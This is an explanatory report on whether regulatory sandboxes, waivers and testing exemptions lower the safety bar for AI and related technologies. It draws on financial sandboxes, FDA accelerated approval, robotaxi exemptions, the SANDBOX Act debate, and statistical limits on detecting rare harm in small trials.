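# Do regulatory sandboxes and exemptions for new technology lower the safety bar for AI?

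## What an exemption for new technology is, and what counts as the safety bar

A novelty exemption is legal relief that lets a company test or sell a new product without meeting every rule that applies to established ones. Governments have granted such relief to financial start-ups, makers of driverless cars and, more recently, developers of artificial intelligence (AI). A regulator may waive one design rule for one manufacturer or admit a group of firms to a supervised trial, and a legislature may exempt a whole stage of development from a law. Whether an exemption makes people less safe depends partly on what counts as safety, since it can weaken a legal requirement without causing more injuries.

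### Why regulators grant relief

Officials wrote many safety rules for the products that existed at the time. They wrote American vehicle standards for cars with a human driver, a steering wheel and pedals. In July 2026, Funk reported in *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* that US regulators had cleared Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, to deploy up to 2,500 cars without steering wheels over two years. Tosin Akintola called it the first commercial exemption for a driverless car in Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026). A steering wheel does little for passengers who aren't expected to steer, but a rule written for cars that have one can keep a driverless car off the road however well it drives. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the agency responsible, is still writing performance requirements for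 such vehicles, so the exemption is a temporary measure until new rules exist.

Some evidence about a new technology comes only from its use. In *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in British finance, gave the example of automated investment advice. A firm could offer its software to a limited number of customers and have human advisers review each recommendation before any trade went through. The firm would then learn how customers respond to the software and how its advice compares with a person's. A simulation on existing data would put no customers at risk, but the FCA noted that it could not show how people behave when they do not know they are in a test.

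Another argument for exemptions is that they can reduce delay. The FCA cited estimates that regulatory uncertainty can lengthen the time to market by about a third, at a cost of about 8% of a product's lifetime revenue, and can cut company valuations by about 15%. These estimates come from studies of medical technology and biopharmaceuticals, and they measure losses to companies. Delays in medicine can also harm patients. *Drugs Intended to Treat Life-threatening and Severely-debilitating Illnesses*, a 1988 rule in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), sets up faster procedures for such drugs, especially where patients have no satisfactory alternative. A late cancer drug can lead to deaths, while a late payments app loses its maker revenue and inconveniences its customers, so the strength of the argument depends on how much people need the product.

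### Five instruments

| Instrument | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver | A regulator decides that a named rule will not apply to a named participant, or that it will not enforce the rule | Zoox may deploy cars without steering wheels |
| Regulatory sandbox | A firm tests a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with rules relaxed and sometimes not | A British firm offers automated investment advice to a few customers while the FCA watches |
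| Testing permit | A regulator licenses a company to try a product in public | California licenses companies to test driverless cars on its roads |
| Conditional approval | A regulator lets a product go on sale on early evidence and requires the rest afterwards | US regulators approve a cancer drug because it shrinks tumours, before anyone knows whether patients live longer |
| Testing carve-out | A legislature leaves research or testing before sale outside a law, or under lighter duties | The EU's AI Act exempts much of the research and testing that precedes a system's sale |

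Anyone whose work fits the wording of a testing carve-out can usually rely on it without applying, and the regulator may never learn who did. Waivers, permits, approvals and sandbox places all require an application, so an official knows who holds one and can attach conditions to it.

A sandbox can also include other instruments. In its British sandbox, the FCA planned to offer restricted authorisations that covered only the test, individual guidance on how the rules applied, letters promising no enforcement action, and waivers. A firm could therefore go through the sandbox without having any rule waived. The FCA intended to issue the letters only where it was reasonably satisfied that a test broke none of its requirements. If a test would break a rule, a waiver was the only option. The FCA could grant one only if complying with the rule would be unduly burdensome or would not serve the rule's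 purpose, and if the waiver would not harm the FCA's own objectives. It could not waive requirements that came from EU law.

Other bodies use the word "sandbox" differently. In *Regulatory Sandboxes in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defined a sandbox as a limited form of waiver or flexibility and described participants as obtaining relief from specific legal provisions. Because definitions vary, the number of sandboxes is a poor guide to how many rules have been relaxed.

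The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grants accelerated approval, the best-known American form of conditional approval, to drugs that treat a serious or life-threatening condition and fill an unmet medical need. Novelty alone does not qualify a drug, so accelerated approval is not an exemption for new technology. The cancer drug pembrolizumab gained roughly 18 of its approved uses this way between September 2014 and February 2024, according to *Here's How FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway Has Evolved Since '24* (Anbil, 2026). Doctors had already been prescribing it for years when the FDA approved the later uses.

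The FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), a draft guidance that the agency had not finalized when Anbil wrote in May 2026, describes the pathway. A company first shows that its drug affects a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour shrinkage that is reasonably likely to predict longer or better life. The FDA approves the drug on that basis. The company must then complete a confirmatory trial to verify that patients benefit, disclose the remaining uncertainty on the label, and report progress about every 180 days. If the trial fails, or the company does not pursue it diligently, the FDA may withdraw the approval by a fast procedure. The FDA acknowledges that patients may suffer side effects from a drug that turns out not to help them, and that smaller or shorter trials yield less information about harms that are rare or slow to appear.

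That bargain is why the drug record is still informative here. People are exposed to the product before the usual proof exists, the proof is supposed to follow, and the law provides for an exit from special treatment through full compliance, withdrawal of the product or a change in the rule. According to *Accelerated Approval*, by the advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research, the FDA created the pathway in 1992 to speed HIV/AIDS drugs. It therefore offers more than three decades of decisions to examine, far more than any AI sandbox. The analogy is weakest on consent, because a patient with a fatal illness and no other treatment has a reason to accept uncertainty that a pedestrian crossing in front of a robotaxi does not.

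### How sandboxes spread from finance to AI

The idea of the sandbox came from *FinTech Futures*, a March 2015 review of financial technology by the UK Government's Chief Scientific Adviser, which proposed areas of safe experimentation "much like in medical trials". The Chancellor of the Exchequer adopted the recommendation in that month's Budget, according to a later UK Government case study. The Financial Conduct Authority announced its plan in November 2015 and opened to applications in May 2016. Financial regulators elsewhere quickly copied it, and the OECD reported 73 financial sandboxes in 57 jurisdictions by late 2020 and about 100 sandboxes of all kinds by 2023. The OECD also cited a 2019 finding that a quarter of regulators had launched theirs without first studying feasibility, demand or side effects. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* cites a 2025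 count of 31 national sandboxes for AI. The EU's AI Act obliges member states to set them up, and in July 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan recommended them to federal agencies. Sandboxes vary widely in what they offer. The French data protection authority gives participants advice, while Utah's AI office can exempt them from state law or cap their fines for up to two years.

### Four measures of the safety bar

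People who argue over whether an exemption "lowers the bar" often mean different things by "the bar." This report distinguishes four meanings. Legal duty is what the law requires of the product and its maker. The evidence threshold is how much proof of safety or benefit a regulator demands before the product reaches the public. The harm rate is harm per use, mile or patient, compared with a stated baseline. Recourse is whether injured people can claim damages and regulators can impose penalties.

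In an invented example, a port city requires a licensed helmsman aboard every passenger ferry. A company builds a ferry that steers itself and obtains a one-year waiver from that rule on a single route. Before any passenger boards, the port authority requires 3,000 empty crossings with a log of every near miss, whereas an ordinary ferry needs only a morning's inspection. Passengers can still sue, and the authority can still impose fines. The waiver lowers the legal duty, the test crossings raise the evidence threshold, and recourse is unchanged. The effect on the harm rate is unknown until someone compares injuries per crossing with the figure for crewed ferries. If the waiver had also barred lawsuits, it would have reduced recourse even if the ferry never hurt anyone.

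American vehicle law similarly separates a design rule from the level of safety. Section 30113 of title 49 of the U.S. Code (2018) lists several grounds for exempting a vehicle from a standard. One applies where the standard would stop a manufacturer from selling a vehicle that is at least as safe overall as nonexempt vehicles. The test for low-emission vehicles is looser and allows some reduction in safety, as long as it is not unreasonable. A manufacturer in substantial economic hardship that has tried in good faith to comply can apply on a ground that specifies no safety level. Even under the strictest of these tests, the regulator must predict whether the exempted cars will be as safe, because they have not yet driven many miles among the public.

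When a regulator gives up its own power to punish a firm, it can unintentionally weaken customers' claims against the firm too. The FCA wrote in 2015 that its no-enforcement letters would bind only the FCA and would not limit a firm's liability to its customers. But it warned in an appendix to the same report that letters, guidance and waivers might all hamper claims for damages for breach of statutory duty. Under a waiver, the scheme that compensates customers of failed financial firms would pay only if the firm had also broken the general law, for instance through negligence.

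Relief from one duty may also bring new ones. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* says that, in the first two groups of firms to use the British sandbox, the FCA asked some to hold extra capital, some to test whether intruders could break into their systems, and some to have a qualified adviser review their automated advice. A tally of legal duties has to include these additions as well as whatever the FCA waived.

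### Why the results are hard to compare

A lawyer can read legal duty and recourse off the documents. A harm rate needs a comparison, and exemptions make poor material for one.

Firms volunteer for a sandbox, and a regulator then chooses among them. The FCA's entry criteria included a good prospect of benefit to consumers and proof that the firm had put resources into understanding the rules and reducing the risks. The law professor Hilary Allen reports in *Regulatory Sandboxes* that when an international network of financial regulators tried a cross-border sandbox, it received 38 applications, passed nine and saw two firms reach live testing. She points out that such a sample leaves out firms that designed their products to comply from the start and firms that claim the law does not cover them. The latter may well include some of the firms a regulator should worry about most. Customers also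 choose whether to take part. The FCA expected that if tests required informed consent, cautious people would stay out, and that those who joined might behave differently because they knew about the test. A clean record from well-prepared firms and willing customers is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if every firm had the same relief.

Correcting for the selection afterwards is also hard. The OECD found that officials often use desk research, with no common standard, to judge whether a product is innovative, so an evaluator would struggle to work out why officials admitted one applicant and rejected a similar one.

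Closer supervision can raise or lower the number of recorded incidents. Suppose an ordinary firm reports one incident in five and a supervised firm reports all of them. If both cause harm at the same rate, the supervised firm will look five times as dangerous. But supervision also prevents harm. An adviser who checks automated recommendations before customers act on them will catch some of the bad ones. The record will then reflect the combined performance of the software and the adviser, although customers will have only the software once the exemption ends and the adviser leaves.

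Sandboxes and exemptions usually lack a matched control group. Drug regulation makes some provision for one, since the FDA's draft guidance advises against accelerated approval where an adequate and well-controlled confirmatory trial will be infeasible. In its 2015 plan, the FCA listed informed consent, as used in clinical trials, as one possible safeguard, but it preferred to agree protections case by case and set no general requirement for a control group. A test of automated advice against human advisers would have provided some comparison. Allen notes that economists studying participants in financial sandboxes have mostly looked at funding, survival and patents, which are outcomes for the firms.

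Even with good records, an evaluator has to choose what to compare the technology with. A fair comparison for a robotaxi is with human drivers on the same streets, at the same hours and in the same weather. The choice is harder for an AI system that gives medical advice, because it may do worse than a doctor but better than the web search its users would otherwise have relied on. An evaluator could honestly report either result.

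## Three views of what exemptions do to safety

Because matched comparisons are rare, people tend to judge exemptions by how they expect regulators and companies to behave. Critics expect a regulator to give up real protections and then side with the firms it has admitted. Supporters expect the regulator to notice dangers sooner than it would from the outside. The OECD and many economists think either can happen, depending on the exemption's terms.

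### The case that exemptions lower the bar

In her 2025 review of ten years of financial sandboxes, Allen argues that suspending rules that protect customers and the financial system exposes people to the harm those rules guard against. Defenders of sandboxes answer that the regulator substitutes conditions tailored to the product, but Allen expects those conditions to be weaker. The regulator works them out with the firm, which may not understand or care about the harm its business could do. Where the technology is complex, officials are likely to defer to the firm's expertise. The people who would suffer the harm may have no way to find out what the two sides agreed or to object to it. The OECD, which views sandboxes more favorably, partly supports her last point. Its guide for officials, the *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit* (2025), states that regulators and participants normally draw up testing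 plans in strict confidence, although it also encourages regulators to publish data and reports afterwards.

Allen's second worry is regulatory capture, the tendency of a regulator to put the interests of the industry it oversees ahead of the public's. Even without bribes, an agency that gets most of its information from companies, and seldom consults consumer groups or independent researchers, can come to adopt the companies' views. Allen argues that a sandbox makes this more likely, because officials have picked the firm and share some responsibility for its success. The law professor Deirdre Ahern calls a regulator in this position a "cheerleader". Such an agency may also be slow to share what it learns with agencies that are running trials of other firms. Allen notes that before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators failed to discuss risks that fell under more than one agency.

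Supporters usually justify the extra risk by pointing to the knowledge that sandboxes produce. Allen thinks this knowledge is poor because the sample of firms is skewed, and that regulators could get much of it with fewer resources anyway. She cites a 2019 report by the office of the UN Secretary-General's special advocate for inclusive finance and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which concluded that regulators could settle most of the questions raised in sandbox tests without a live test. Almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed for the report had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox takes. Many financial agencies already run innovation offices that advise firms without granting waivers, and if the advice is what helps, adding a waiver increases risk for little gain.

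Allen also disputes that innovation is a public benefit in itself. She cites the legal scholars Cristie Ford and Quinn Ashkenazy, who argue that loosening rules makes most sense in industries where little is changing. AI doesn't fit that description. Venture capital funds put $3.9 billion into generative AI start-ups in the third quarter of 2024, not counting a $6.6 billion round for OpenAI. Allen would prefer to "tame" AI, a term used by Michael Hsu, a former acting head of the US national bank regulator, for making a technology conform to existing standards even if that slows it down.

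Allen's doubts about the usefulness of generative AI are partly dated, because they rested in part on failures from 2024, such as a model miscounting the letters in "strawberry", and models have become far more capable since. Her account of how regulators behave doesn't depend on those examples. If anything, officials have a stronger reason to want the trial to succeed when the product is more capable.

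Advocacy groups have focused on whether temporary relief would stay temporary under the SANDBOX Act, Senator Ted Cruz's bill to let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules. A February 2026 copy of AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, dates the proposal to 10 September 2025 and lists the bill as not enacted. *SANDBOX Act Puts Public Safety on the Chopping Block*, from the consumer group Public Citizen, predicts that the program would pressure Congress to roll back safeguards permanently, because the White House science office could cite sandbox activity when it recommended rules for repeal. The group's J.B. Branch objected that the bill treats Americans as test subjects. Nicole Alvarez and Adam Conner made a similar argument a year later in the Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, calling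 the bill "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation".

In *The Rise of OIRA 2.0*, Goodwin worries more about who would get the exemptions. He expects that a White House office with the power to exempt individual businesses would use it to do political favours. His organisation and dozens of others signed the Center for Progressive Reform's *Joint Letter to Congress Opposing the SANDBOX Act (S. 2750)*.

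Allen gives a reason to fear that exemptions will become permanent. Once a company has customers and employees, enforcing the original rule may mean closing the company, and few officials want to do that. She cites law professor Douglas Sarro's study of Canadian sandboxes for cryptocurrency firms, where the regulatory relief outlasted the trial.

The argument about rollbacks assumes that the suspended rule protects someone. That is a reasonable assumption about a rule requiring lenders to hold capital, but not about one requiring a steering wheel in a driverless car. Allen accepts that rules sometimes have to change, but she would prefer regulators to change them for a whole industry, for instance by matching licence conditions to risk. This would be fairer to firms outside the sandbox, but if the new rule turned out to be a mistake, it could expose many more people at once than a trial with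 a few hundred customers would.

Whether guidance would work as well as an exemption depends on what is holding a product back. The OECD distinguishes rules that are costly to follow, rules whose application is uncertain, and rules that forbid the product. Guidance can clear up uncertainty, but it can't make a forbidden product legal, so the maker of such a product needs an exemption or a new rule.

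Of the objections to sandboxes, regulatory capture is the hardest to dismiss and to measure. Allen gives good reasons to expect it, but an agency that has inspected the same few banks for decades may also be tempted to go easy on them, even without a sandbox. Showing that sandboxes make capture worse would require cases where officials saw a danger in a trial and did not act on it. Allen closes by noting that there is little hard evidence that sandboxes have improved public welfare. There is also little hard evidence that they have caused harm, so a reader's conclusion will depend on whether the burden of proof lies with the firm that wants relief from the rules or with the people who would refuse it.

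### The case that supervision keeps the bar or raises it

Wolf-Georg Ringe, a professor of law and finance at the University of Hamburg, made the opposite case on the Oxford Law Blogs in 2023. He described an AI debate between those who want strict rules to protect people's rights and those who fear that early rules would stifle innovation, and he proposed the sandbox as a third option.

His main premise is that legislation is slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and Ringe didn't expect it to bind anyone until 2025 or 2026. Such a law is very difficult to revise once passed, but a regulator with a sandbox can adjust the conditions of a test as the technology changes. Controlled testing also lets the firm and the regulator find and reduce risks before the product reaches everyone, and it helps the regulator write better rules.

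Ringe wanted sandboxes to offer real relief from the rules. The draft AI Act he was reading allowed countries to open sandboxes but gave their authorities no power to depart from the Act's requirements, and he dismissed this as closer to a symbolic marketing trick. He called for an experimentation clause, a legal provision that lets a supervisor apply ordinary rules flexibly during a test. In his account, this would give companies a reason to come forward and talk candidly, so the regulator would get information in exchange for the waiver. Ringe admitted that a sandbox could go wrong through inadequate safeguards or unforeseen consequences, and that it needs expensive, expert staff. He judged these drawbacks small compared with the technology's benefits, but quantified neither.

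Whether supervision raises the safety bar depends heavily on what would have happened without the sandbox. If no rule blocks a new chatbot, its maker can release it without a regulator watching, so a sandbox can only add scrutiny. If a rule does block it, the sandbox exposes people to a product they would not otherwise have used. Supervision then has to offset the risk of that exposure, which is much harder than adding scrutiny to a product that would have been released anyway.

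A pilot in Singapore shows what supporters mean by seeing problems early. *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust*, an OECD post that followed a webinar in November 2025, describes how 17 organisations deploying AI worked with 16 specialist testers. One chatbot handled questions in English safely but leaked confidential information when prompted in Mandarin. It is better to learn this in a test than from customers. But a company can commission a test in a second language without any relief from the law, so the example, though good evidence for testing, is only weak evidence for waivers.

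Cruz also promises safeguards. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz: AI Policy Should Harness the Power of American Ingenuity*, he says a sandbox is "NOT a free pass", since each company would have to sign an agreement to mitigate risks to health and consumers. The Reason Foundation's *Sen. Ted Cruz proposes federal regulatory sandbox to encourage AI innovation, development* notes that the draft bill leaves consumers' claims for damages intact, so they would keep at least some recourse. It also argues for acting product by product, because a temporary rule for a single product is easier to pass than a new rule for a whole industry.

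The bill's backers want different things from it. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *WTAS*, a collection of endorsements, Meta welcomed a scope broad enough for many businesses to take part, not only a select few. A broad scope would partly answer the complaint about favoured firms, but it would also give officials many more tests to watch. The Abundance Institute liked the bill for creating "real pathways for permanent reforms", and Americans for Tax Reform hoped it would produce a list of bad rules for Congress to remove quickly. Public Citizen also expects temporary relief to lead to repeal, but it dreads that outcome because it disagrees with these groups about whether the rules are worth keeping.

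Lawfare's examples from groups that want AI rules relaxed show that "outdated rule" can mean very different things. The Foundation for American Innovation pointed to transport regulations that assume a human operator, which may not suit driverless vehicles. The US Chamber of Commerce wanted to relax lenders' duty to explain why they rejected a credit application, because some AI models are too difficult to understand fully. That duty is still useful to rejected borrowers, who may need the explanation to spot an error or challenge it. Waiving it would reduce lenders' legal obligations and, in practice, weaken borrowers' recourse.

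The remaining argument is that if a new product is safer than what people use now, each month of delay hurts someone. A hypothetical example shows what this argument assumes. Suppose 100,000 people would use a new device each year, but existing rules would delay it for two years. The older device it would replace seriously injures 10 of those people a year.

| Injuries a year with the new device | What the regulator does | Effect of early entry over two years |
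|---|---|---|
| 6 | Leaves it on sale | 8 fewer injuries |
| 14 | Leaves it on sale | 8 more injuries |
| 14 | Withdraws it after six months | 2 more injuries |

A longer delay makes the gain or loss bigger, but the harm rate determines which it is, and nobody knows that rate when the company applies. The last row shows why supervision matters. If the device is as likely to be worse as better, and the regulator can reliably spot a bad one within six months, early entry could prevent eight injuries or cause two extra. If the regulator can't, the potential gain and loss cancel out, and the loss keeps growing for as long as the device stays on sale. Over six months, the worse device would cause about seven injuries, against five from the old one, and an official could easily put that down to bad luck.

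Some arguments for speed have no bearing on supervision. Lawfare notes that many of Cruz's public arguments, including competition with China, would support deregulating AI in general. If competition with China justifies waiving a rule, it equally justifies repealing the rule without any trial, agreement or reporting. Such an argument may justify accepting more risk, but it can't show that the risk is low.

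### The case that design decides

The OECD warned in 2023 that badly specified sandboxes can harm consumers, competition and personal data, but it credited well-run ones with informing better rules. On this view, whether an exemption lowers safety depends on how it is specified and run.

Economists who study law base their view on incentives. A company knows more about its product than the regulator does and doesn't bear the whole cost of the injuries the product causes, so it has reason to release early and keep quiet about faults. A sandbox can change this by rewarding firms that report problems. The regulator might offer them advice, quicker entry or relief from fines, while leaving them liable to anyone they injure. Waiving both fines and liability would give firms less reason to be careful, and they would report fewer faults if the regulator punished every one they reported.

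In its 2025 toolkit, written with Croatia's economy ministry, the OECD asks regulators to begin by justifying the sandbox. They should check that they have the legal authority to grant exemptions, that more than one company wants the sandbox, and that the technology is mature enough for a trial to be informative. They should weigh the benefits against the risks and the resources available. They should also ask whether a live test is necessary, since an advice centre or an ordinary impact assessment might be enough. If the answer on any of these points is no, the sandbox should not go ahead at this stage.

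Four kinds of term then do most of the work.

| Term | How it protects people | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Entry test | Officials admit only products that need relief, from firms that have planned for the risks | Officials lack the expertise to judge the product, or choose a firm for its publicity value |
| Cap on users, area or time | A fault can hurt only so many people | The trial is too small for a rare fault to appear, or officials lift the cap too soon |
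| Reporting | The regulator hears about faults while it can still act | The firm reports late, or no official has time to follow up |
| Exit | Someone has to decide whether the product complies, leaves the market or justifies a new rule | Officials keep extending the relief because the alternative is closing a business |

The OECD recommends tight limits at first, which regulators can relax in stages if the test proves safe, and closer monitoring for riskier products. It tells regulators not to open a sandbox until they know how each possible exit would work in law. It also treats a successful test as separate from permission to sell, since a trial can run as planned and still give the regulator grounds to prohibit the product. The OECD also says either party should be able to end a test at any time. That protects customers when something goes wrong, but it also lets a firm leave when the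 results begin to look bad, so the regulator needs to keep the data from trials that stopped early.

Companies and their advisers broadly accept this approach. The privacy and data policy think tank CIPL (2025) lists transparent entry and exit criteria, fixed timelines, structured feedback and adequate resources among the conditions for success.

Keeping to a good sandbox design is harder than writing one. Britain's data protection regulator accepted ten of 63 applicants to its sandbox in 2019, and the OECD expects market pressure to enlarge such programs as companies realise that a place gives them a competitive advantage. The OECD contrasts the small groups in the Financial Conduct Authority's sandbox with the 56,000 licensed financial firms in Britain that might want to join. A larger program would have to automate some of its work, but supporters say sandboxes are safe largely because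 officials watch participants closely.

Governments also compete for firms, and Plato-Shinar and Godwin warn in *Regulatory Cooperation in AI Sandboxes* of a race to the bottom in which authorities offer ever broader concessions to attract them. They propose detailed agreements between regulators, modelled on Britain's Digital Securities Sandbox, where the FCA and the Bank of England consult early and tell each other about material investigations. Such agreements should stop a firm from playing two British regulators off against each other, but would do little to stop it from moving to a more lenient country.

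According to *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust*, Korea's experience shows that excessive requirements can deter participants, especially smaller companies. A sandbox with the strictest safeguards might therefore attract only the most careful firms, and the regulator would learn little about the rest.

The "design decides" view is also hard to disprove, because when a sandbox goes badly, its defenders can always find a flaw in the design. To test the view, they would have to name in advance the terms that should reduce injuries, then compare programs with and without them. The same OECD post proposes measuring success by faster entry for compliant products, clearer regulation and updated laws, so a regulator could do well on all three without knowing whether anyone had been hurt.

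Allen agrees that careful design can reduce some of the risks, but she objects that governments start designing a sandbox before asking whether one is appropriate. The OECD's toolkit now tells them to ask that first. Allen and the OECD still disagree about how often an honest regulator would find a sandbox appropriate.

### Five questions of fact

Part of the disagreement is about values, such as how much risk a company may impose on people who never agreed to a trial, and accident records can't settle that part. But the three views also imply different answers to five questions that evidence could settle.

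1. Can a small trial detect rare harm? Supervision protects people only from faults that show themselves. If dangerous faults are too rare to appear among a few hundred users, a clean trial tells the regulator little, and lifting the cap because of it exposes the wider public to a risk that nobody has measured.

2. Does earlier entry cause more harm than it prevents? The answer turns on the harm rate of the new product compared with whatever people would have used in the meantime. It could easily be yes for one kind of product and no for another.

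3. Does the postponed proof arrive? Asking for evidence later is a smaller concession than never asking for it. But a company that is already selling a product has less reason to finish a study that might take it off the market.

4. Do regulators get truthful information, and do they act on it? These can fail separately. A firm may hide a fault, or it may report the fault promptly to an agency that does nothing. Only the second would be a sign of capture, and better reporting rules wouldn't cure it.

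5. Do exemptions end? An expiry date proves little if officials can keep extending it. Even a change in the rule, which counts as an exit, needs a closer look: a legislature might repeal a requirement because trials showed that it protected nobody, or because the exempt company had grown too big to close.

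## How much a small trial can reveal about rare harm

If nobody gets hurt in a trial, the product may be harmless, or too few people may have used it for a rare danger to appear. According to the rule of three, after n independent uses without an injury, the true injury rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level.

### The rule of three

Suppose each use has a probability r of injuring someone. The chance that one use goes well is 1 − r, and the chance that n uses in a row all go well is (1 − r)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of r at which such a lucky run would happen only 5% of the time:

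(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When r is small, ln(1 − r) is very close to −r, so r is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, more than 95% of trials of that size would produce at least one injury. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for n above 30, so that they would not mistake a report of no complications for proof of no risk.

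| Uses without an injury | Upper limit on the injury rate | Injuries per million uses at that limit | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 12,000 | 98% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | 37% |

A trial of 250 uses can rule out an injury rate of one in 20. It would almost always miss a harm with a one in 10,000 chance per use, and even a trial of 10,000 uses would miss it more than a third of the time.

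The 1.2% is an upper limit, and a regulator who treats it as an estimate will overstate the risk. Suppose an established product injures 0.5% of its users and a new one has injured none of its first 250. Comparing 1.2% with 0.5% makes the new product look more than twice as dangerous, though nothing in the trial suggests that it is. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that such comparisons mix two methods, and that the pessimism compounds when analysts combine several limits. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend using everything already known about the product and carrying the whole range of uncertainty into later calculations.

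The limit also applies only to the average rate across all users. Drug-safety staff apply the rule separately to age and sex groups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If only 200 of the 10,000 users were over 80 and none of them were harmed, the limit for that group would be 1.5%, 50 times the limit for the whole trial.

Many harms also happen without the product, so a trial is unlikely to record zero cases of them even if the product is safe. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of an inhaled painkiller in 1,250 patients. If none of them had developed liver problems, the rule of three would have put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases in such a population even without the drug, so they added a control group of similar size.

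### Why 275 million miles

Road deaths are so rare that applying the rule to them requires very large trials. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

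| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles with no such event to show a rate no worse | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The last column allows for some events and gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of that size. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND's billion-mile estimates for relying on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes a test that allows for up to ten fatal crashes. That objection doesn't apply to the 275-million-mile figure, which Kalra and Paddock calculated without the normal distribution.

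Requiring zero deaths over 275 million miles would fail many cars that are safer than human drivers. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would be involved in about three deaths over that distance, so they would have a 5% chance of passing. Cars twice as safe would pass 22% of the time, and cars ten times as safe would still fail about one attempt in four. A test that allowed one death would pass more of the safer cars, but it would take about 435 million miles to keep the 5% figure for cars only as safe as human drivers.

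The company has to choose between these tests in advance. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues explain in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) that extending a failed test gives a dangerous system another chance to pass by luck. The company must start again or use a method designed for repeated looks at the data. A regulator who extends a sandbox trial until the figures improve creates the same problem.

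The 275 million figure also holds only if each mile carries the same risk and deaths are independent, which they would not be if a fault hit a whole fleet on the same icy morning. The test miles must resemble later driving, and the cars must not change. Kalra and Paddock also treated the human death rate as fixed, although it had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. Their rate included motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile as road users overall. Excluding motorcyclists would lower the human rate and raise the mileage required.

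Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The company still doesn't report deaths as a separate outcome, because that is too few miles for a statistically significant result.

### Ways to shorten the test

A small trial can instead count lesser injuries, which are common enough to show a difference within a few million miles. However, fewer injuries may not mean fewer deaths. The two rise and fall together to some extent among human drivers, but a driverless car might avoid nearly every minor collision and still make a rare, lethal mistake that no human would make. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries partly because counting serious injuries alone would make a system look safer than it is if its worst crashes tended to kill.

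Near misses are more common still. An analyst can split the injury rate into two parts:

injury rate = near-miss rate × share of near misses that end in injury

If a product has a near miss once in 100 uses, a trial of 10,000 uses will record about 100 near misses, enough for a reasonable estimate of their rate. If one near miss in 50 ends in injury, the injury rate is one in 5,000 uses. A small trial can measure the near-miss rate but usually not the share of near misses that end in injury, which may have to come from an older product. Betschinske and colleagues found no established method for adjusting such figures to a new system. They also describe studies that predicted collision rates from how close cars came to crashing. The predictions agreed with traffic statistics and needed much less driving, but they depended heavily on how the researchers measured closeness.

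In simulation, developers can have a child run out from behind a parked van thousands of times without endangering anyone. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) describes the idea of driving tens of billions of virtual miles, farther than any test fleet could drive. The results are only as good as the virtual sensors, weather and pedestrians, and developers may leave out the situation that later kills someone. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed simulation and other shortcuts and concluded that none could fully replace road tests.

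Evidence gathered before a road test can also reduce the number of miles the test needs. In one example in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a statistical method that includes such evidence cuts the requirement from 275 million death-free miles to 69 million. That reduction isn't justified if the earlier evidence is weak.

### Expert agreement and software updates

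Trials of AI advice often compare the system's decisions with an expert's, as Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals does in its review phases. Agreement is quick to measure, but the harm rate depends on what happens to patients after those decisions.

Suppose a doctor agrees with all 250 of a system's decisions to renew a prescription. By the rule of three, the disagreement rate is probably below 1.2%, but the injury rate could be higher or lower. If the doctor and the system both relied on a record that omitted a patient's kidney disease, they would agree and the patient could still be harmed. A doctor who sees the system's answer first may also be inclined to accept it. Disagreement doesn't necessarily mean harm either, since the system may be right or the choice may make no difference to the patient.

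Measuring outcomes requires following patients for long enough and looking for the right injuries. When a study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. A review that ends when the doctor approves the prescription does badly on thoroughness and length of follow-up. Expert review is still worth having because it can catch gross errors before anyone takes a pill.

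The rule of three treats every use as a test of the same product, but software updates change the product during the trial. Betschinske and colleagues note that even small changes to a system can shift its behaviour enough to make earlier evidence unrepresentative. An update that fixes one fault may introduce another. If a trial has 250 uses a month and the company changes the software every month, each version's own record cannot rule out a rate of harm below 1.2%, however long the trial runs.

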